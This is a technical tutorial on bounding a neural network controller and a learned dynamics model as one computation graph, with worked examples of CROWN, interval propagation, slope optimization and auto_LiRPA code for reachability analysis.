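# Bounding a neural network controller and a neural network plant model as one computation graph

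## How linear bounds pass through a computation graph

A neural network controller is a neural network that takes the state of a physical system, such as the position and speed of a vehicle, and returns a control input, such as a steering angle or a motor torque. Engineers call the system under control the plant. Where they lack accurate equations for it, they can train a second neural network, a dynamics network, to predict the next state from the current state and the control input. Plant and controller form a closed loop: the control input changes the next state, and the next state determines the next control input. With π for the controller and f for the dynamics network, one time step is

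next x = f(x, π(x)).

Simulating this loop from a thousand starting states guarantees nothing about any other starting state. A verifier is a program that covers a whole region at once. Its user specifies a box of initial states, with a lower and an upper limit for each state variable, and asks whether every state in the box leads only to safe states. Since f and π are both neural networks, the verifier can treat them as one large function of the initial state. It then bounds that function above and below with linear functions, which are easy to minimize and maximize over a box. The method comes from research on whether small changes to an image's pixels could change the label a classifier gives it.

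### Reachable sets and over-approximation

The reachable set after t steps contains every state the loop can be in after t steps from the initial set. Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, defines it recursively, starting with the initial set at step 0 and applying the loop to the reachable set at step t to get the one at step t+1. Safety requires that the last reachable set lie inside a goal set and that no reachable set on the way overlap the states to avoid at that time.

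Computing the exact set of reachable states is intractable for nonlinear loops with neural networks, so verifiers compute larger sets. A method is sound if its sets contain every state the loop can reach, however loose they are. If a sound method's set contains no unsafe states, the exact set contains none either. An overlap with the unsafe states is inconclusive, because the loop may be unsafe or the bound may be too loose.

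Bounds over several time steps can be computed step by step or by unrolling the loop. Step-by-step analysis encloses the states after one step in a box and starts the next step from that box. Unrolled analysis chains several copies of the loop into one larger function and bounds it without boxes in between. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) calls these recursive reachability analysis and one-shot verification. The recursive version accumulates error, but each of its sub-problems contains only a few copies of the controller and is often more tractable. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) describes the same trade-off, in which bounding more steps together avoids the over-approximation at each step but takes more computation.

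Much of the accumulated error is the wrapping effect, the growth caused by starting each step from an over-approximation of the previous step's result. It occurs even when each step's box is as tight as possible. For example, if a plant rotates every state by 45 degrees about the origin and the initial set is an upright square centred there, the smallest upright box around the rotated square has twice the square's area. The next step rotates that whole box and doubles the area again. After eight steps, the true set is back where it started, but the computed box has 256 times its area.

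### The loop as a graph

Verifiers work on a computation graph, a directed graph without cycles whose nodes are elementary operations and whose edges carry their results. In the definition of Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, there are three types of node:

- An input node passes on an external variable, hᵢ = xᵢ, which may range over a specified set.
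- A constant node holds a fixed vector, hᵢ = cᵢ, such as a trained weight.
- An operator node applies a fixed operation Hᵢ to the values of its parents, the nodes with edges leading into it.

The paper's smallest example is ReLU(2x − 1) + 3, where ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). Its graph has four operator nodes: multiply by 2, subtract 1, apply ReLU, and add 3.

Over a fixed number of time steps, the computation graph of a feedback loop has no cycles, because the next state is a different node from the current one. The graph of f(x, π(x)) differs from that of a plain network because the state node has more than one outgoing edge. One edge leads into the controller, and another, a skip connection, leads directly into the dynamics network. In a residual next-state model, which predicts the change of state and adds it to the current state, a further edge runs from the state to the final addition. The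 bounding algorithm applies the same rules to the nodes and edges of the controller and the plant, so if it is correct for general graphs, it is also correct for this one.

### Relaxing one operation at a time

A linear relaxation of an operation is a pair of linear functions that bound it from below and above over a given input range. An affine operation, Mx + c, is its own exact relaxation. Every weight layer of a network is affine, so all the looseness in the bounds comes from the nonlinear nodes.

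For ReLU the relaxation depends on the range l to u of its input:

| Input range | Lower line | Upper line |
|---|---|---|
| u ≤ 0 (always off) | 0 | 0 |
| l ≥ 0 (always on) | x | x |
| l < 0 < u (unstable) | αx, with any α from 0 to 1 | u(x − l)/(u − l) |

If a neuron's input range [l, u] does not cross zero, the ReLU is linear over that range and the relaxation is exact. Only an unstable neuron, whose range crosses zero, introduces error. Its upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU curve, and its lower line passes through the origin with a free slope α, which a verifier can set by a rule or optimize. At x = 0, where the true output is 0, the upper line equals −lu/(u − l). This is 0.5 for a range of −1 to 1 and 5 for a range of −10 to 10, so the error grows in proportion to the range. Splitting the initial box into smaller ones narrows these ranges and so tightens the result.

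Products occur when plant equations or a stability certificate join the graph. For p between p₁ and p₂ and q between q₁ and q₂, McCormick's inequalities give two lower and two upper bounds:

- pq ≥ q₁p + p₁q − p₁q₁ and pq ≥ q₂p + p₂q − p₂q₂
- pq ≤ q₁p + p₂q − p₂q₁ and pq ≤ q₂p + p₁q − p₁q₂

Each bound follows from multiplying out two factors whose signs are known. For example, rearranging (p − p₁)(q − q₁) ≥ 0 gives the first bound. Any weighted average of the two lower bounds is also a lower bound, and the same holds for the upper bounds.

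The curvature of a sine changes sign, so its bounding lines depend on where the input range lies. If the range lies between 0 and π, the curve bends downward, so the straight line between its end points is a lower bound and a tangent is an upper bound. Between −π and 0, the reverse holds. If the range includes parts of both intervals, both bounds are suitably chosen tangents.

### The backward pass

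Backward bound propagation, the method that gave CROWN its name in this field, starts at the output and substitutes relaxations until only the input is left. Suppose the task is a lower bound on one output F(x), say one coordinate of the next state. The algorithm maintains an inequality

F(x) ≥ Σ Aᵢhᵢ + d,

where Aᵢ is the coefficient of node i and d a constant. At the start the output node has coefficient 1 and everything else is 0, so the inequality is the trivial F(x) ≥ F(x). The algorithm then eliminates one node at a time.

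To eliminate node i, it replaces hᵢ by a linear function of the node's parents. Which of the two relaxations it may use depends on the sign of the coefficient. If Aᵢ is positive, a smaller hᵢ makes the term smaller, so the lower relaxation is the safe one. If Aᵢ is negative, a larger hᵢ makes the term smaller, and the upper relaxation is the safe one. With A⁺ for the positive part of the coefficient and A⁻ for the negative part, parent j receives

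A⁺ · (lower slope) + A⁻ · (upper slope),

and d changes by the same combination of the two intercepts. Where a node has several parents, each receives its own share.

A node can also have several successors, as the state does in a closed loop. The algorithm must add up the contributions from all of them before processing the node, so it keeps a count of each node's unprocessed successors and processes the node only when that count reaches zero.

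In the end, only the input has a coefficient, which gives F(x) ≥ a·x + b for all x in the box. To concretize this bound, or turn it into a number, we set each input with a positive coefficient to its lower limit and each input with a negative coefficient to its upper limit. Upper bounds on F work the same way with the relaxations swapped. A next state with n coordinates needs n lower and n upper bounds, which the implementation stacks as rows of matrices and propagates together.

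*Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi et al., 2020) proves that this procedure is sound on any graph without cycles, as long as every operation has a valid relaxation. The inequality holds at the start, and each elimination replaces a term with something no larger, so the inequality still holds afterwards. The counting rule ensures that the algorithm visits each operator node exactly once, after every node that depends on it, so no eliminated node can acquire a coefficient again.

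The same paper has an example small enough to follow by hand. Two inputs, x₁ between −2 and 2 and x₂ between −1 and 3, pass through two layers of ReLUs. The letters are added here for readability:

- a = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂) and b = ReLU(−3x₁ + 4x₂)
- c = ReLU(4a − 2b) and e = ReLU(2a + b)
- y = −2c + e

The inputs of a, b and c range from −5 to 7, −10 to 18 and −36 to 28 respectively, so these three neurons are unstable. The input of e is never negative, so e equals 2a + b exactly. The lower slope α is 0 for every unstable neuron.

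To bound y from below, start with −2c + e. The coefficient of c is negative, so c gives way to its upper line, 0.4375(4a − 2b) + 15.75. Now a has two contributions, −3.5 by way of c and +2 by way of e, which add up to −1.5. For b they are 1.75 and 1, together 2.75. The inequality has become y ≥ −1.5a + 2.75b − 31.5. Next, a has a negative coefficient and takes its upper line, (7/12)(2x₁ + x₂ + 5), while b has a positive one and takes its lower line, 0. This gives

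y ≥ −1.75x₁ − 0.875x₂ − 35.875,

whose smallest value over the box, at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, is −42. The true minimum is −33.

### Intermediate bounds

In the example, the input ranges of the ReLUs were given. In practice, the user supplies only the initial box, and the verifier must compute all the other ranges, called intermediate bounds, before it can relax anything.

According to Li and colleagues, the simplest and tightest way to get the input ranges of the ReLUs is to call the backward algorithm recursively. The verifier treats the input of a ReLU as the output of a smaller graph, bounds it in terms of the initial box, and concretizes those bounds to get a numeric range. This is immediate for the first layer, because its inputs are affine functions of the state. Each later layer can then use the relaxations of the layers before it. In the joined graph of a closed loop, the backward pass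 for a neuron in the dynamics network runs through the controller as well as along the skip connection, so the neuron's range accounts for the control input's dependence on the state.

Errors still accumulate from neuron to neuron. A loose range for an early neuron widens the gap between its two lines, which loosens the ranges of later neurons. Some of these may then count as unstable even though no real trajectory switches them between active and inactive.

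The recursion also accounts for most of the computation. One backward pass for a single output takes about as long as computing a gradient. Full recursion needs such a pass for every node that requires a range, and Xu and colleagues considered this too computationally demanding for the large image networks they were training. In *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Lyu, Guo and colleagues (2021) state that the computation grows with the square of the number of layers, so unrolling twice as many time steps would take about four times the work. They also needed more than 12 gigabytes of memory to verify one image on a small convolutional network with four layers. Controllers are often far smaller, with tens of neurons per layer, so full recursion remains an option for them. For larger graphs, hybrid methods compute the intermediate bounds in a less demanding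 way and use the backward pass only for the output.

### Intervals and the forward mode

The cheapest such method is interval bound propagation, which passes a separate lower and upper number through every operation. For a weight layer with positive part W⁺, negative part W⁻ and bias v, the new limits are

lower = W⁺l + W⁻u + v and upper = W⁺u + W⁻l + v,

and a ReLU is applied to both limits directly. The whole computation costs about as much as running the network twice.

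Interval arithmetic records the range of each value but not how the value depends on the inputs. If x lies between −1 and 1, it puts x − x between −2 and 2, even though x − x is always 0. This is a serious defect in a closed loop, because a stabilizing controller pushes against the current state. Once the control input is reduced to a range, the calculation has to allow for the strongest push in the wrong direction at every state.

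Everett measured how much this matters on a double integrator, a plant given by linear equations rather than learned, with a controller of two layers of five ReLUs each. The error was the area of the computed rectangle divided by the area of the smallest rectangle around sampled states, minus one. It was 654,556 when the verifier reduced CROWN's bounds on the controller to a range of control inputs before applying them to the plant, and 1,590 when it kept them as linear functions of the state. Both methods took about 0.02 seconds. So even good bounds on the controller lose most of their value if the verifier concretizes them before they reach the plant.

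The forward mode lies between intervals and the backward pass. It bounds every node below and above by linear functions of the input, computing these bounds from the input towards the output. This keeps the dependence on the input but fixes the relaxation of each neuron's contribution too early. On the small network above, whose true output range is −33 to about 18.86, intervals give −56 to 32, the forward mode gives −56 to 24.29, and the backward pass gives −42 to 24.29.

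The forward mode gives −56 rather than −42 because it bounds the inputs of c and e separately. It sets a to its upper line where a has coefficient −3.5 and to 0 where a has coefficient +2, although a cannot be both large and zero. The backward pass adds the two coefficients, which partly cancel, before it relaxes a. At the worst corner, a's upper line equals 7, so the forward mode loses 2 × 7 = 14, which is the full difference between the bounds. A closed loop has the same structure wherever the state affects the next state through more than one path.

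The compute needed for forward propagation scales with the number of inputs, and for backward propagation with the number of outputs. This favours backward propagation for image classifiers, which have many pixels and few classes, but in a closed loop both numbers equal the dimension of the state. A single forward pass also computes all the intermediate bounds, so it can be a reasonable way to get them when the state is low-dimensional.

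Lyu and colleagues showed that interval propagation is CROWN with constant lines. They also proved that CROWN is at least as tight as a layer-by-layer forward method, which is at least as tight as interval propagation. The theorem assumes that each unstable ReLU, whose input ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, has a lower line that never falls below 0 on that range. CROWN's default rule does not always satisfy this assumption, because it minimizes the area between the two lines by setting the lower line's slope α to 1 when u exceeds |l| and to 0 otherwise. For ReLU(2x − 1) + 3 with x between 0 and 2, the ReLU's input runs from −1 to 3, so the rule picks α = 1 and gives a lower bound of 2. Interval propagation gives the exact minimum, 3.

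The choice of lower line can matter a great deal. On an image classifier trained with interval bounds, one forward method with the default rule certified none of 100 test images, while plain intervals certified about 30. With the lower line fixed at 0, the forward method did as well as intervals. On a normally trained network, the default rule was usually better than fixing the line at 0. No fixed rule is best for every network, which is a good reason to optimize α instead.

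### From CROWN to α,β-CROWN

CROWN dates from 2018, when several groups were developing similar bounds. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that these methods fit one framework. The earlier Fast-Lin and DeepZ gave the lower and upper lines the same slope. CROWN and DeepPoly dropped that restriction and got better results. Salman and colleagues also used more than 22 CPU-years to compute the best possible convex relaxation of individual layers, and found it only slightly better than existing bounds that are fast to compute. In 2020 Xu and colleagues released auto_LiRPA, a software library for linear bound propagation on general graphs. Until then, the bounds for each new network architecture had to be derived by hand. *Fast and Complete* (2020), which introduced α-CROWN, used these bounds as the bounding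 step of branch and bound, a procedure that repeatedly splits a problem and bounds the parts. α-CROWN also optimizes the slopes. β-CROWN (2021) splits on whether an individual neuron is on or off, and optimizes additional multipliers that incorporate this information into the bounds.

The verifier α,β-CROWN combines these parts. According to Li and colleagues' 2026 tutorial, it accepts arithmetic, powers, exponentials, trigonometric functions, the common activation functions, matrix products, convolutions and softmax. It can also bound derivatives by adding nodes that compute them to the graph. Newer additions include GenBaB, which splits on nonlinearities other than ReLU; Clip-and-Verify, which uses linear constraints to trim the input region; and cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that tighten a relaxation.

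For a closed loop, the user writes an ordinary PyTorch module that calls the controller, passes the state and the control input to the dynamics network, and returns the next state. The solver returns a box for the next state and, on request, the linear bounds used to compute it. By default, it refines the box by branch and bound for up to 360 seconds; if limited to one iteration, it returns the plain CROWN bound. The tutorial's reachability example has no controller. It is a residual model, x + 0.1·N(x), where N has two hidden layers of 16 ReLUs and x is between −1 and 1. For longer horizons, the tutorial repeats the one-step bound from each new set. This is step-by-step analysis, so it is subject to the wrapping effect.

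## A one-dimensional loop worked by hand: skip connections and residual models

A loop with one state variable, one controller neuron and one neuron in the dynamics network is small enough to bound by hand, and it already contains every kind of path that larger loops have:

- The controller is u = −ReLU(x).
- The dynamics network is N(x, u) = 3u + ReLU(x + u).
- The next state is next x = x + h·N(x, u), with a step length h of 0.5.

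The initial x lies between −1 and 2. If x is negative, the control input is 0, the dynamics network returns ReLU(x) = 0, and the state does not change. If x is positive, the control input is −x. This makes x + u zero and N equal to −3x, so the next state is x − 1.5x = −0.5x. States from 0 to 2 therefore also land between −1 and 0, and the true range of next x is [−1, 0].

### Three bounds on the same step

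Interval propagation bounds ReLU(x) within [0, 2], and so u within [−2, 0]. Adding the ranges of x and u gives [−3, 2] for x + u, so the output of the neuron in the dynamics network lies in [0, 2]. Since 3u lies in [−6, 0], N lies in [−6, 2]. Adding half of that range to the range of x gives [−4, 3], which is seven times as wide as the true range.

A seemingly more careful method bounds the controller first and then runs CROWN on the dynamics network, with x in [−1, 2] and u in [−2, 0] as independent inputs. Again x + u ranges from −3 to 2. This reaches further below zero than above it, so CROWN's usual rule sets the lower line's slope α to 0, and the upper line is 0.4(x + u + 3). Substituting both lines gives

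x + 1.5u ≤ next x ≤ 1.2x + 1.7u + 0.6.

The left side is smallest at x = −1 and u = −2, where it equals −4. The right side is largest at x = 2 and u = 0, where it equals 3, so the result is again [−4, 3].

A better verifier for the dynamics network could not tighten these bounds, because −4 and 3 are the exact extremes over that rectangle of states and control inputs. The problem is that the rectangle includes pairs the controller never produces, such as x = −1, u = −2 and x = 2, u = 0. The controller outputs −2 only at x = 2. In *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021) criticize earlier methods for applying both extremes of the control input at every state, which no controller does outside pathological cases.

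CROWN on the joined graph keeps u as a function of x. The controller's neuron has inputs from −1 to 2, so α is 1 and the relaxation is

x ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ (2/3)(x + 1).

Before relaxing the neuron in the dynamics network, the verifier needs the range of its input, x + u = x − ReLU(x). Subtracting the ReLU's lower line from x gives the upper bound, x + u ≤ x − αx = 0 with α = 1. Subtracting the upper line gives the lower bound, x + u ≥ (x − 2)/3 ≥ −1. The input therefore lies in [−1, 0], so the neuron is inactive for every initial state. Its output is exactly 0 and needs no relaxation. When the controller was bounded separately, the same neuron had an input range of [−3, 2] and counted as unstable.

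What remains is next x = x − 1.5·ReLU(x). The same two lines now give

- next x ≥ x − 1.5·(2/3)(x + 1) = −1, and
- next x ≤ x − 1.5x = −0.5x, which is at most 0.5.

| Method | Bounds on next x | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation | [−1, 0] | 1 |
| Interval propagation | [−4, 3] | 7 |
| Controller first, then CROWN on the dynamics network | [−4, 3] | 7 |
| CROWN on the joined graph | [−1, 0.5] | 1.5 |

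The lower bound is exact. The upper bound is 0.5 too high because, at x = −1, the controller's lower line is −1 while the true ReLU is 0. A different slope for that line would reduce the excess.

The slope rule comes from *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018), which introduced CROWN. With it, CROWN certified perturbations 19 to 26 per cent larger than Fast-Lin did on the paper's large image classifiers. But the rule sets each neuron's slope separately, regardless of where the neuron's output goes next. In this loop, the slope it sets happens to be ideal for bounding the neuron in the dynamics network but less suitable for bounding the final output.

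### Three paths to one node

Three edges leave the node x, and the backward pass adds up the coefficients that come back along them. For the upper bound on next x:

- The identity path contributes 1.
- The skip connection into the dynamics network contributes 0, because the neuron at its end is inactive.
- The path through the controller contributes −1.5α.

The sum is 1 − 1.5α, which is −0.5 when α = 1. The verifier uses the limits of x to compute a number only after it has this sum.

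Adding the coefficients of the two paths before maximizing over x gives a tighter bound than maximizing each path separately. The combined coefficients give −0.5x, whose maximum is 0.5. Separately, the identity path has a maximum of 2, at x = 2, and the controller path −1.5x has a maximum of 1.5, at x = −1. These maxima add up to 3.5, which is worse even than the bound from interval propagation, because they occur at opposite ends of the range of x and x cannot be at both ends at once.

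The node u also has two successors, since the control input enters the dynamics network through the term 3u and through the neuron. The neuron's inactivity hides this here, but it shows if the intermediate bounds come from interval propagation. The neuron then has the range [−3, 2] and the upper line 0.4(x + u + 3), and the upper bound becomes

next x ≤ 1.2x − 1.7·ReLU(x) + 0.6 ≤ −0.5x + 0.6.

The identity path now contributes 1, the skip connection 0.2 and the controller path −1.7, which again add up to −0.5. The result is [−1, 1.1]. Most of the improvement over [−4, 3] remains, because it comes from adding coefficients in the final pass. The rest of the joint bound's advantage, which lowers the upper bound from 1.1 to 0.5, comes from proving the neuron inactive, and that requires computing the intermediate bounds on the joined graph too.

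The coefficients cancel only if they have opposite signs, as they tend to with a stabilizing controller. A controller that pushed the state away from zero would give coefficients of the same sign. Adding those before concretizing tightens the bounds much less, because the separate extremes then tend to occur at the same state.

### What the residual form contributes

The identity path in x + h·N(x, u) is an addition, so its relaxation is exact. The bounding error of a residual model comes only from N, and this error is multiplied by h. A network that predicts the next state directly has no identity path. When the state changes little in one step, the network's layers have to approximate the identity, and the verifier has to relax the neurons that do this.

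The cost is easy to calculate, because ReLUs can represent the identity exactly as x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). On [−1, 2], the usual rule gives ReLU(x) the slope α = 1. The input of ReLU(−x) runs from −2 to 1, so that neuron gets α = 0 and the upper line (2 − x)/3. The bounds on the difference are

(4x − 2)/3 ≤ ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) ≤ (2/3)(x + 1),

which concretize to [−2, 2] instead of [−1, 2]. The function is exactly the identity, but the two neurons have separate relaxations, and at x = −1 the lower bound charges for the worst of both.

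Some verification tools accept only sequential networks, in which each layer takes input only from the previous layer. *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2022) uses this ReLU identity to put closed loops in that format. The plant is linear, with next x = Ax + Bπ(x) + e, and the paper describes the closed loop as a neural network with a skip connection. To remove the connection, it stacks x, −x and the controller's input into one vector. Block-diagonal weight matrices carry the first two parts unchanged through every hidden layer while the controller's weights act on the third, and a final layer with weights [A, −A, B] computes the next state.

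This keeps state and control input in one network, so the bounds can still reflect their dependence. Entesari and Fazlyab reject the alternative of enclosing Ax + e and Bπ(x) in separate sets and adding every point of one to every point of the other, because it enlarges the result unnecessarily. But passing x through ReLUs can also loosen the bounds. If both uses of x in the hand-worked loop pass through ReLUs, the input of the neuron in the dynamics network ranges from −2 to 1, the neuron counts as unstable again, and the bound on the next x grows from [−1, 0.5] to [−2, 2].

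The error arises only for state variables whose range includes zero. On a box from 1 to 2, ReLU(x) is always on, ReLU(−x) is always off, and the identity is exact. Splitting the initial box, as Entesari and Fazlyab do, therefore removes much of the error. However, engineers usually place the target state at zero, so the boxes that matter most near the end of a run tend to include it, and on those boxes the error compounds quickly. For a state that never changes, step-by-step analysis of the ReLU version turns [−1, 2] into [−2, 2], then [−4, 4], then [−8, 8], and reaches [−1024, 1024] after ten steps. With an ordinary addition, the box stays at [−1, 2].

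The lack of a direct path from input to output also causes problems outside closed loops. In *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025) needed to compare a network's output with a linear function of the same input. They chose the solver Marabou because it supports such relations natively, which they say most neural network verifiers do not. A tool that works on general graphs can represent the linear term as one more edge, so it needs no special feature for this.

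### The same calculation in n dimensions

With n state variables, the coefficients become matrices. Suppose that over the ranges in question the dynamics network satisfies N(x, u) ≤ Px + Qu + c, and the controller satisfies Lx + a ≤ π(x) ≤ Ux + b, with each inequality holding coordinate by coordinate. Let Q⁺ and Q⁻ be the positive and negative parts of Q. Then

next x ≤ Mx + d, where M = I + h(P + Q⁺U + Q⁻L) and d = h(Q⁺b + Q⁻a + c).

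The three terms of M that carry the state correspond to the same three paths: I is the identity, hP is the skip connection, and h(Q⁺U + Q⁻L) is the route through the controller. In the hand-worked loop, P is 0, Q is 3 and U is −α, so M is 1 + 0.5·(−3α), as before. For a box with centre m and half-widths r, the largest value of the bound is Mm + |M|r + d, where |M| is the entrywise absolute value of M. In the loop, this is −0.5·0.5 + 0.5·1.5 = 0.5.

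Everett and colleagues use the same construction for plants given by linear equations, with the known matrices A and B in place of I + hP and hQ. For each face of the next set, they pick the upper or lower line for each control input according to the sign of that input's effect on the face.

The backward pass in a joined graph goes slightly further than the formula, which reduces the controller to one fixed pair of matrices L and U. The pass carries each row of hQ back through the controller's neurons and uses that row's signs to select their lines. If two control inputs depend on the same hidden neuron and affect the next state in opposite directions, their contributions cancel at that neuron before the verifier relaxes it.

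The identity matrix is zero off the diagonal, so it can offset a state variable's effect on itself through the controller, but not its effects on other variables. Those effects are the off-diagonal entries of M, and each entry adds to the bound its absolute value times the half-width of the variable it multiplies.

### When a small step helps

In the formula for M, the step length h multiplies everything except I. Over a single step, the gap between the upper and lower linear bounds is h times the gap for N, so a shorter step means a smaller error. With h = 0.1, the hand-worked loop has the lower bound 0.8x − 0.2 and the upper bound 0.7x, which concretize to the exact range, [−1, 1.4]. The joint bound is exact for every h up to 1/3, because the upper bound's slope, 1 − 3h, is not negative. The upper bound is then largest at x = 2, where the controller's lower line touches the ReLU. When h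 is above 1/3, the controller path has a larger effect than the identity path, so the slope is negative and the upper bound is largest at x = −1, where the line is furthest from the curve.

Most of this advantage disappears over a fixed length of time. Five steps of 0.1 cover the same time as one step of 0.5. Step-by-step analysis with the usual slopes gives upper bounds of 1.4, 0.98, 1.078, 0.755 and 0.830, while the true upper limit after five steps is 0.336. The excess is 0.494, compared with 0.5 for the single long step. The computed upper bound rises twice, although the real state never moves away from zero. Before each rise, the box extends less far above zero than below it, so the rule switches α from 1 to 0 and the upper bound no longer includes the controller's push.

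Smaller steps can make the box grow more. Rotating the plant through a full circle in eight turns made the box 16 times as wide, but doing it in a hundred turns of 3.6 degrees makes the box about 366 times as wide. According to Entesari and Fazlyab, the problem is worse when the loop contains neural networks, for example one that approximates a differential equation.

A small h therefore helps with questions about one step, such as whether a stability measure decreases from one state to the next. It helps little in bounding where the loop will be after ten seconds, unless the verifier bounds several steps together. The training data can also limit the choice of h. A dynamics network trained on data sampled every 0.1 seconds has learned the average change over 0.1 seconds. Halving h in the formula produces a different model, and the training provides little evidence of its accuracy.

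### Giving the loop to the tool

In the residual example from the tutorial by Li and colleagues, a single line computes the next state. Closing the loop takes one more line, which calls the controller:

```python
class Loop(nn.Module):
    def __init__(self, controller, net, dt):
        super().__init__()
        self.controller, self.net, self.dt = controller, net, dt

    def forward(self, x):
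        u = self.controller(x)
        return x + self.dt * self.net(torch.cat((x, u), dim=1))
```

The rest is one input box and one call:

```python
x, y = input_vars(1), output_vars(1)
cfg = ConfigBuilder.from_defaults().set("bab/max_iterations", 1)
solver = ABCrownSolver(Loop(controller, net, 0.5), x, y, config=cfg)
box = IOConstraints(input_vars=x,
                    input_constraints=(x >= -1.0) & (x <= 2.0))
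result = solver.compute_bounds(constraints=box, objective=y)
```

With a limit of one iteration, the hand-worked networks have the plain CROWN bound, [−1, 0.5]. The module must return exactly one tensor, so a user who wants bounds on several quantities concatenates them. Every input needs a leading batch dimension, which the module must leave unchanged.

The bounds benefit from the joined graph only if the code meets two conditions. First, it must call the controller inside the module. Bounding the controller in one call and passing its range to a second call as an extra input gives [−4, 3]. Second, the code must add x outside the network as ordinary arithmetic, so that the graph contains an exact identity path.

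Users can also call auto_LiRPA directly by wrapping the same module in a BoundedModule and describing the initial set as a centre and a radius, here 0.5 and 1.5. A method argument, described in auto_LiRPA's *API Usage*, then selects the algorithm. For the hand-worked loop, "IBP" corresponds to the interval propagation result [−4, 3], "CROWN-IBP" to the hybrid result [−1, 1.1], and "CROWN" to [−1, 0.5]. "CROWN-Optimized" also adjusts the slopes. To check the result, users can request the linear coefficients, which should be 0 for the lower bound and −0.5 for the upper in this loop. An upper coefficient near 1 would suggest that the controller's contribution was missing from the bound.

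The default slope rule is called "adaptive" in auto_LiRPA's *Bound Options*, which also lists options that fix α at 0 or 1 or give both lines the same slope. According to that page, the rule picks α = 1 when the upper line's slope exceeds one. But that slope never exceeds one for an unstable ReLU, and the threshold in the paper by Zhang and colleagues works out to one half.

### When an operator is missing

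Besides the arithmetic and activation functions of a typical loop, α,β-CROWN supports the operations that hold one together, such as concatenating, slicing and reshaping tensors, and taking sums, maxima and minima. A plant model with an unusual component may still contain something the library has no relaxation for. auto_LiRPA's *Custom Operators* sets out the remedy:

1. Wrap the operation in a PyTorch function with a symbolic method, so that the library can recognize it when it reads the model through the exchange format ONNX.
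2. Call that function from an ordinary PyTorch module.
3. Write a "Bound" class that tells the library how to bound the operation.
4. Pass a dictionary that links the operation's name to the class when creating the BoundedModule.

The third step contains the mathematics. For the backward pass, the class takes the coefficients at the node and the ranges of the node's inputs, and returns coefficients for each input and the constant terms. For interval propagation, a monotonic operation can use a default rule. The soundness proof by Xu and colleagues assumes a valid relaxation for every operation, so a mistake in this class can invalidate every bound that passes through it without producing an error message.

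Rewriting the operation using supported ones is often safer. For example, a motor with a dead zone might ignore commands between −1 and 1 and reduce the magnitude of larger ones by 1. The expression ReLU(u − 1) − ReLU(−u − 1) reproduces this exactly. The bounds are then sound without new code, but they can be looser than those from a purpose-built relaxation. As with the identity made of two ReLUs, this is because the verifier relaxes each ReLU separately, although the two are never active at once.

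## The same loop again: optimizing slopes and splitting the initial set

CROWN on the joined graph bounds the next state of the hand-worked loop by [−1, 0.5], while the true range is [−1, 0]. A verifier can tighten this bound by changing the slope of the controller neuron's lower line, or by splitting the initial box to shrink the neuron's input range.

### Optimizing the slopes

The lower line αz on an unstable ReLU is valid for every α from 0 to 1. If z is positive, αz is at most z, and if z is negative, αz is at most 0. A verifier can therefore try any slopes in that range without losing soundness. α-CROWN, the method that *Fast and Complete* introduced, uses this freedom to treat the slopes as variables in an optimization problem. For an upper bound U(x, α), the problem is

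minimize over α the maximum over x of U(x, α).

The inner maximum is the usual concretization over the initial box. The verifier uses gradients for the outer minimum. A backward pass consists of ordinary tensor operations, so an automatic differentiation library can calculate how the final number changes with each slope. After each gradient step, the verifier moves any slope outside [0, 1] to the nearer endpoint, which makes this a projected gradient method.

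In the hand-worked loop, the upper bound on the next state uses the controller's lower line twice. The first use is in the intermediate bound, when the verifier computes the input range of the neuron in the dynamics network. The second is in the final pass. Let α′ be the slope for the intermediate bound and α the slope for the final one. Working through both passes gives

next x ≤ [(1 + t) − (1.5 + t)α]·x + t, where t = (1 − α′)/(3 − 2α′).

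The number t is the step length, 0.5, times the slope of the upper line on the neuron in the dynamics network. It is 0 when α′ = 1, because that choice proves the neuron inactive. Maximizing over x from −1 to 2 gives these bounds:

| Intermediate slope α′ | Final slope α | Upper bound on next x |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 0 | 8/11 | 0.33 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0 |

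The bound in the last row is exact. With α′ = 1, the final bound is (1 − 1.5α)x, and setting α = 2/3 makes the coefficient zero, so the bound is 0 over the whole box. CROWN's usual rule allows only slopes of 0 or 1, which excludes 2/3.

Gradient steps get close to it quickly. Starting from CROWN's slopes, α′ = α = 1, the derivative of the bound with respect to α is 1.5. A step size of 0.1 moves α to 0.85 and then to 0.7, and the bound falls from 0.5 to 0.275 and then to 0.05. The third step overshoots to α = 0.55, where the bound is 0.35. The derivative there is −3, so the fourth step returns α to 0.85, and the cycle repeats. Each of these bounds is valid, so the verifier can keep the best one, but getting closer to 0 requires smaller steps. Implementations therefore reduce the step size as they go.

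Optimizing the slopes also tightens the bounds at later time steps. Once the real state is in [−1, 0], it stops changing. Step-by-step analysis with the usual slopes gives upper bounds that cycle through 0.5, 0.75 and 1.125 indefinitely. With optimized slopes, it gives [−1, 0] at the first step and every later one.

### Why the intermediate bounds need their own slopes

The controller's neuron needs slope 1 for the intermediate bound but 2/3 for the final bound, because there the path through the controller has a coefficient of −1.5 and the identity path only 1. If both bounds must use the same slope, the best value is about 0.70, which gives a bound of 0.19.

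Separate slopes also let α-CROWN find tighter bounds than a linear program, even though solving a linear program takes more computation. A linear program can use both lower bounds on a ReLU, 0 and z, at once. According to *Fast and Complete*, CROWN with ideal slopes matches the linear program if both use the same intermediate bounds. But the linear program must keep these bounds fixed, since making them variables would make the problem nonlinear, while α-CROWN can improve them during the optimization. In the loop, setting α′ to 0 gives the neuron in the dynamics network a range of −1 to 2. With that range fixed, the linear program's best upper bound is 1/3, the same as CROWN's with α = 8/11. α-CROWN can lower the upper bound to 0 by also raising α′ to 1.

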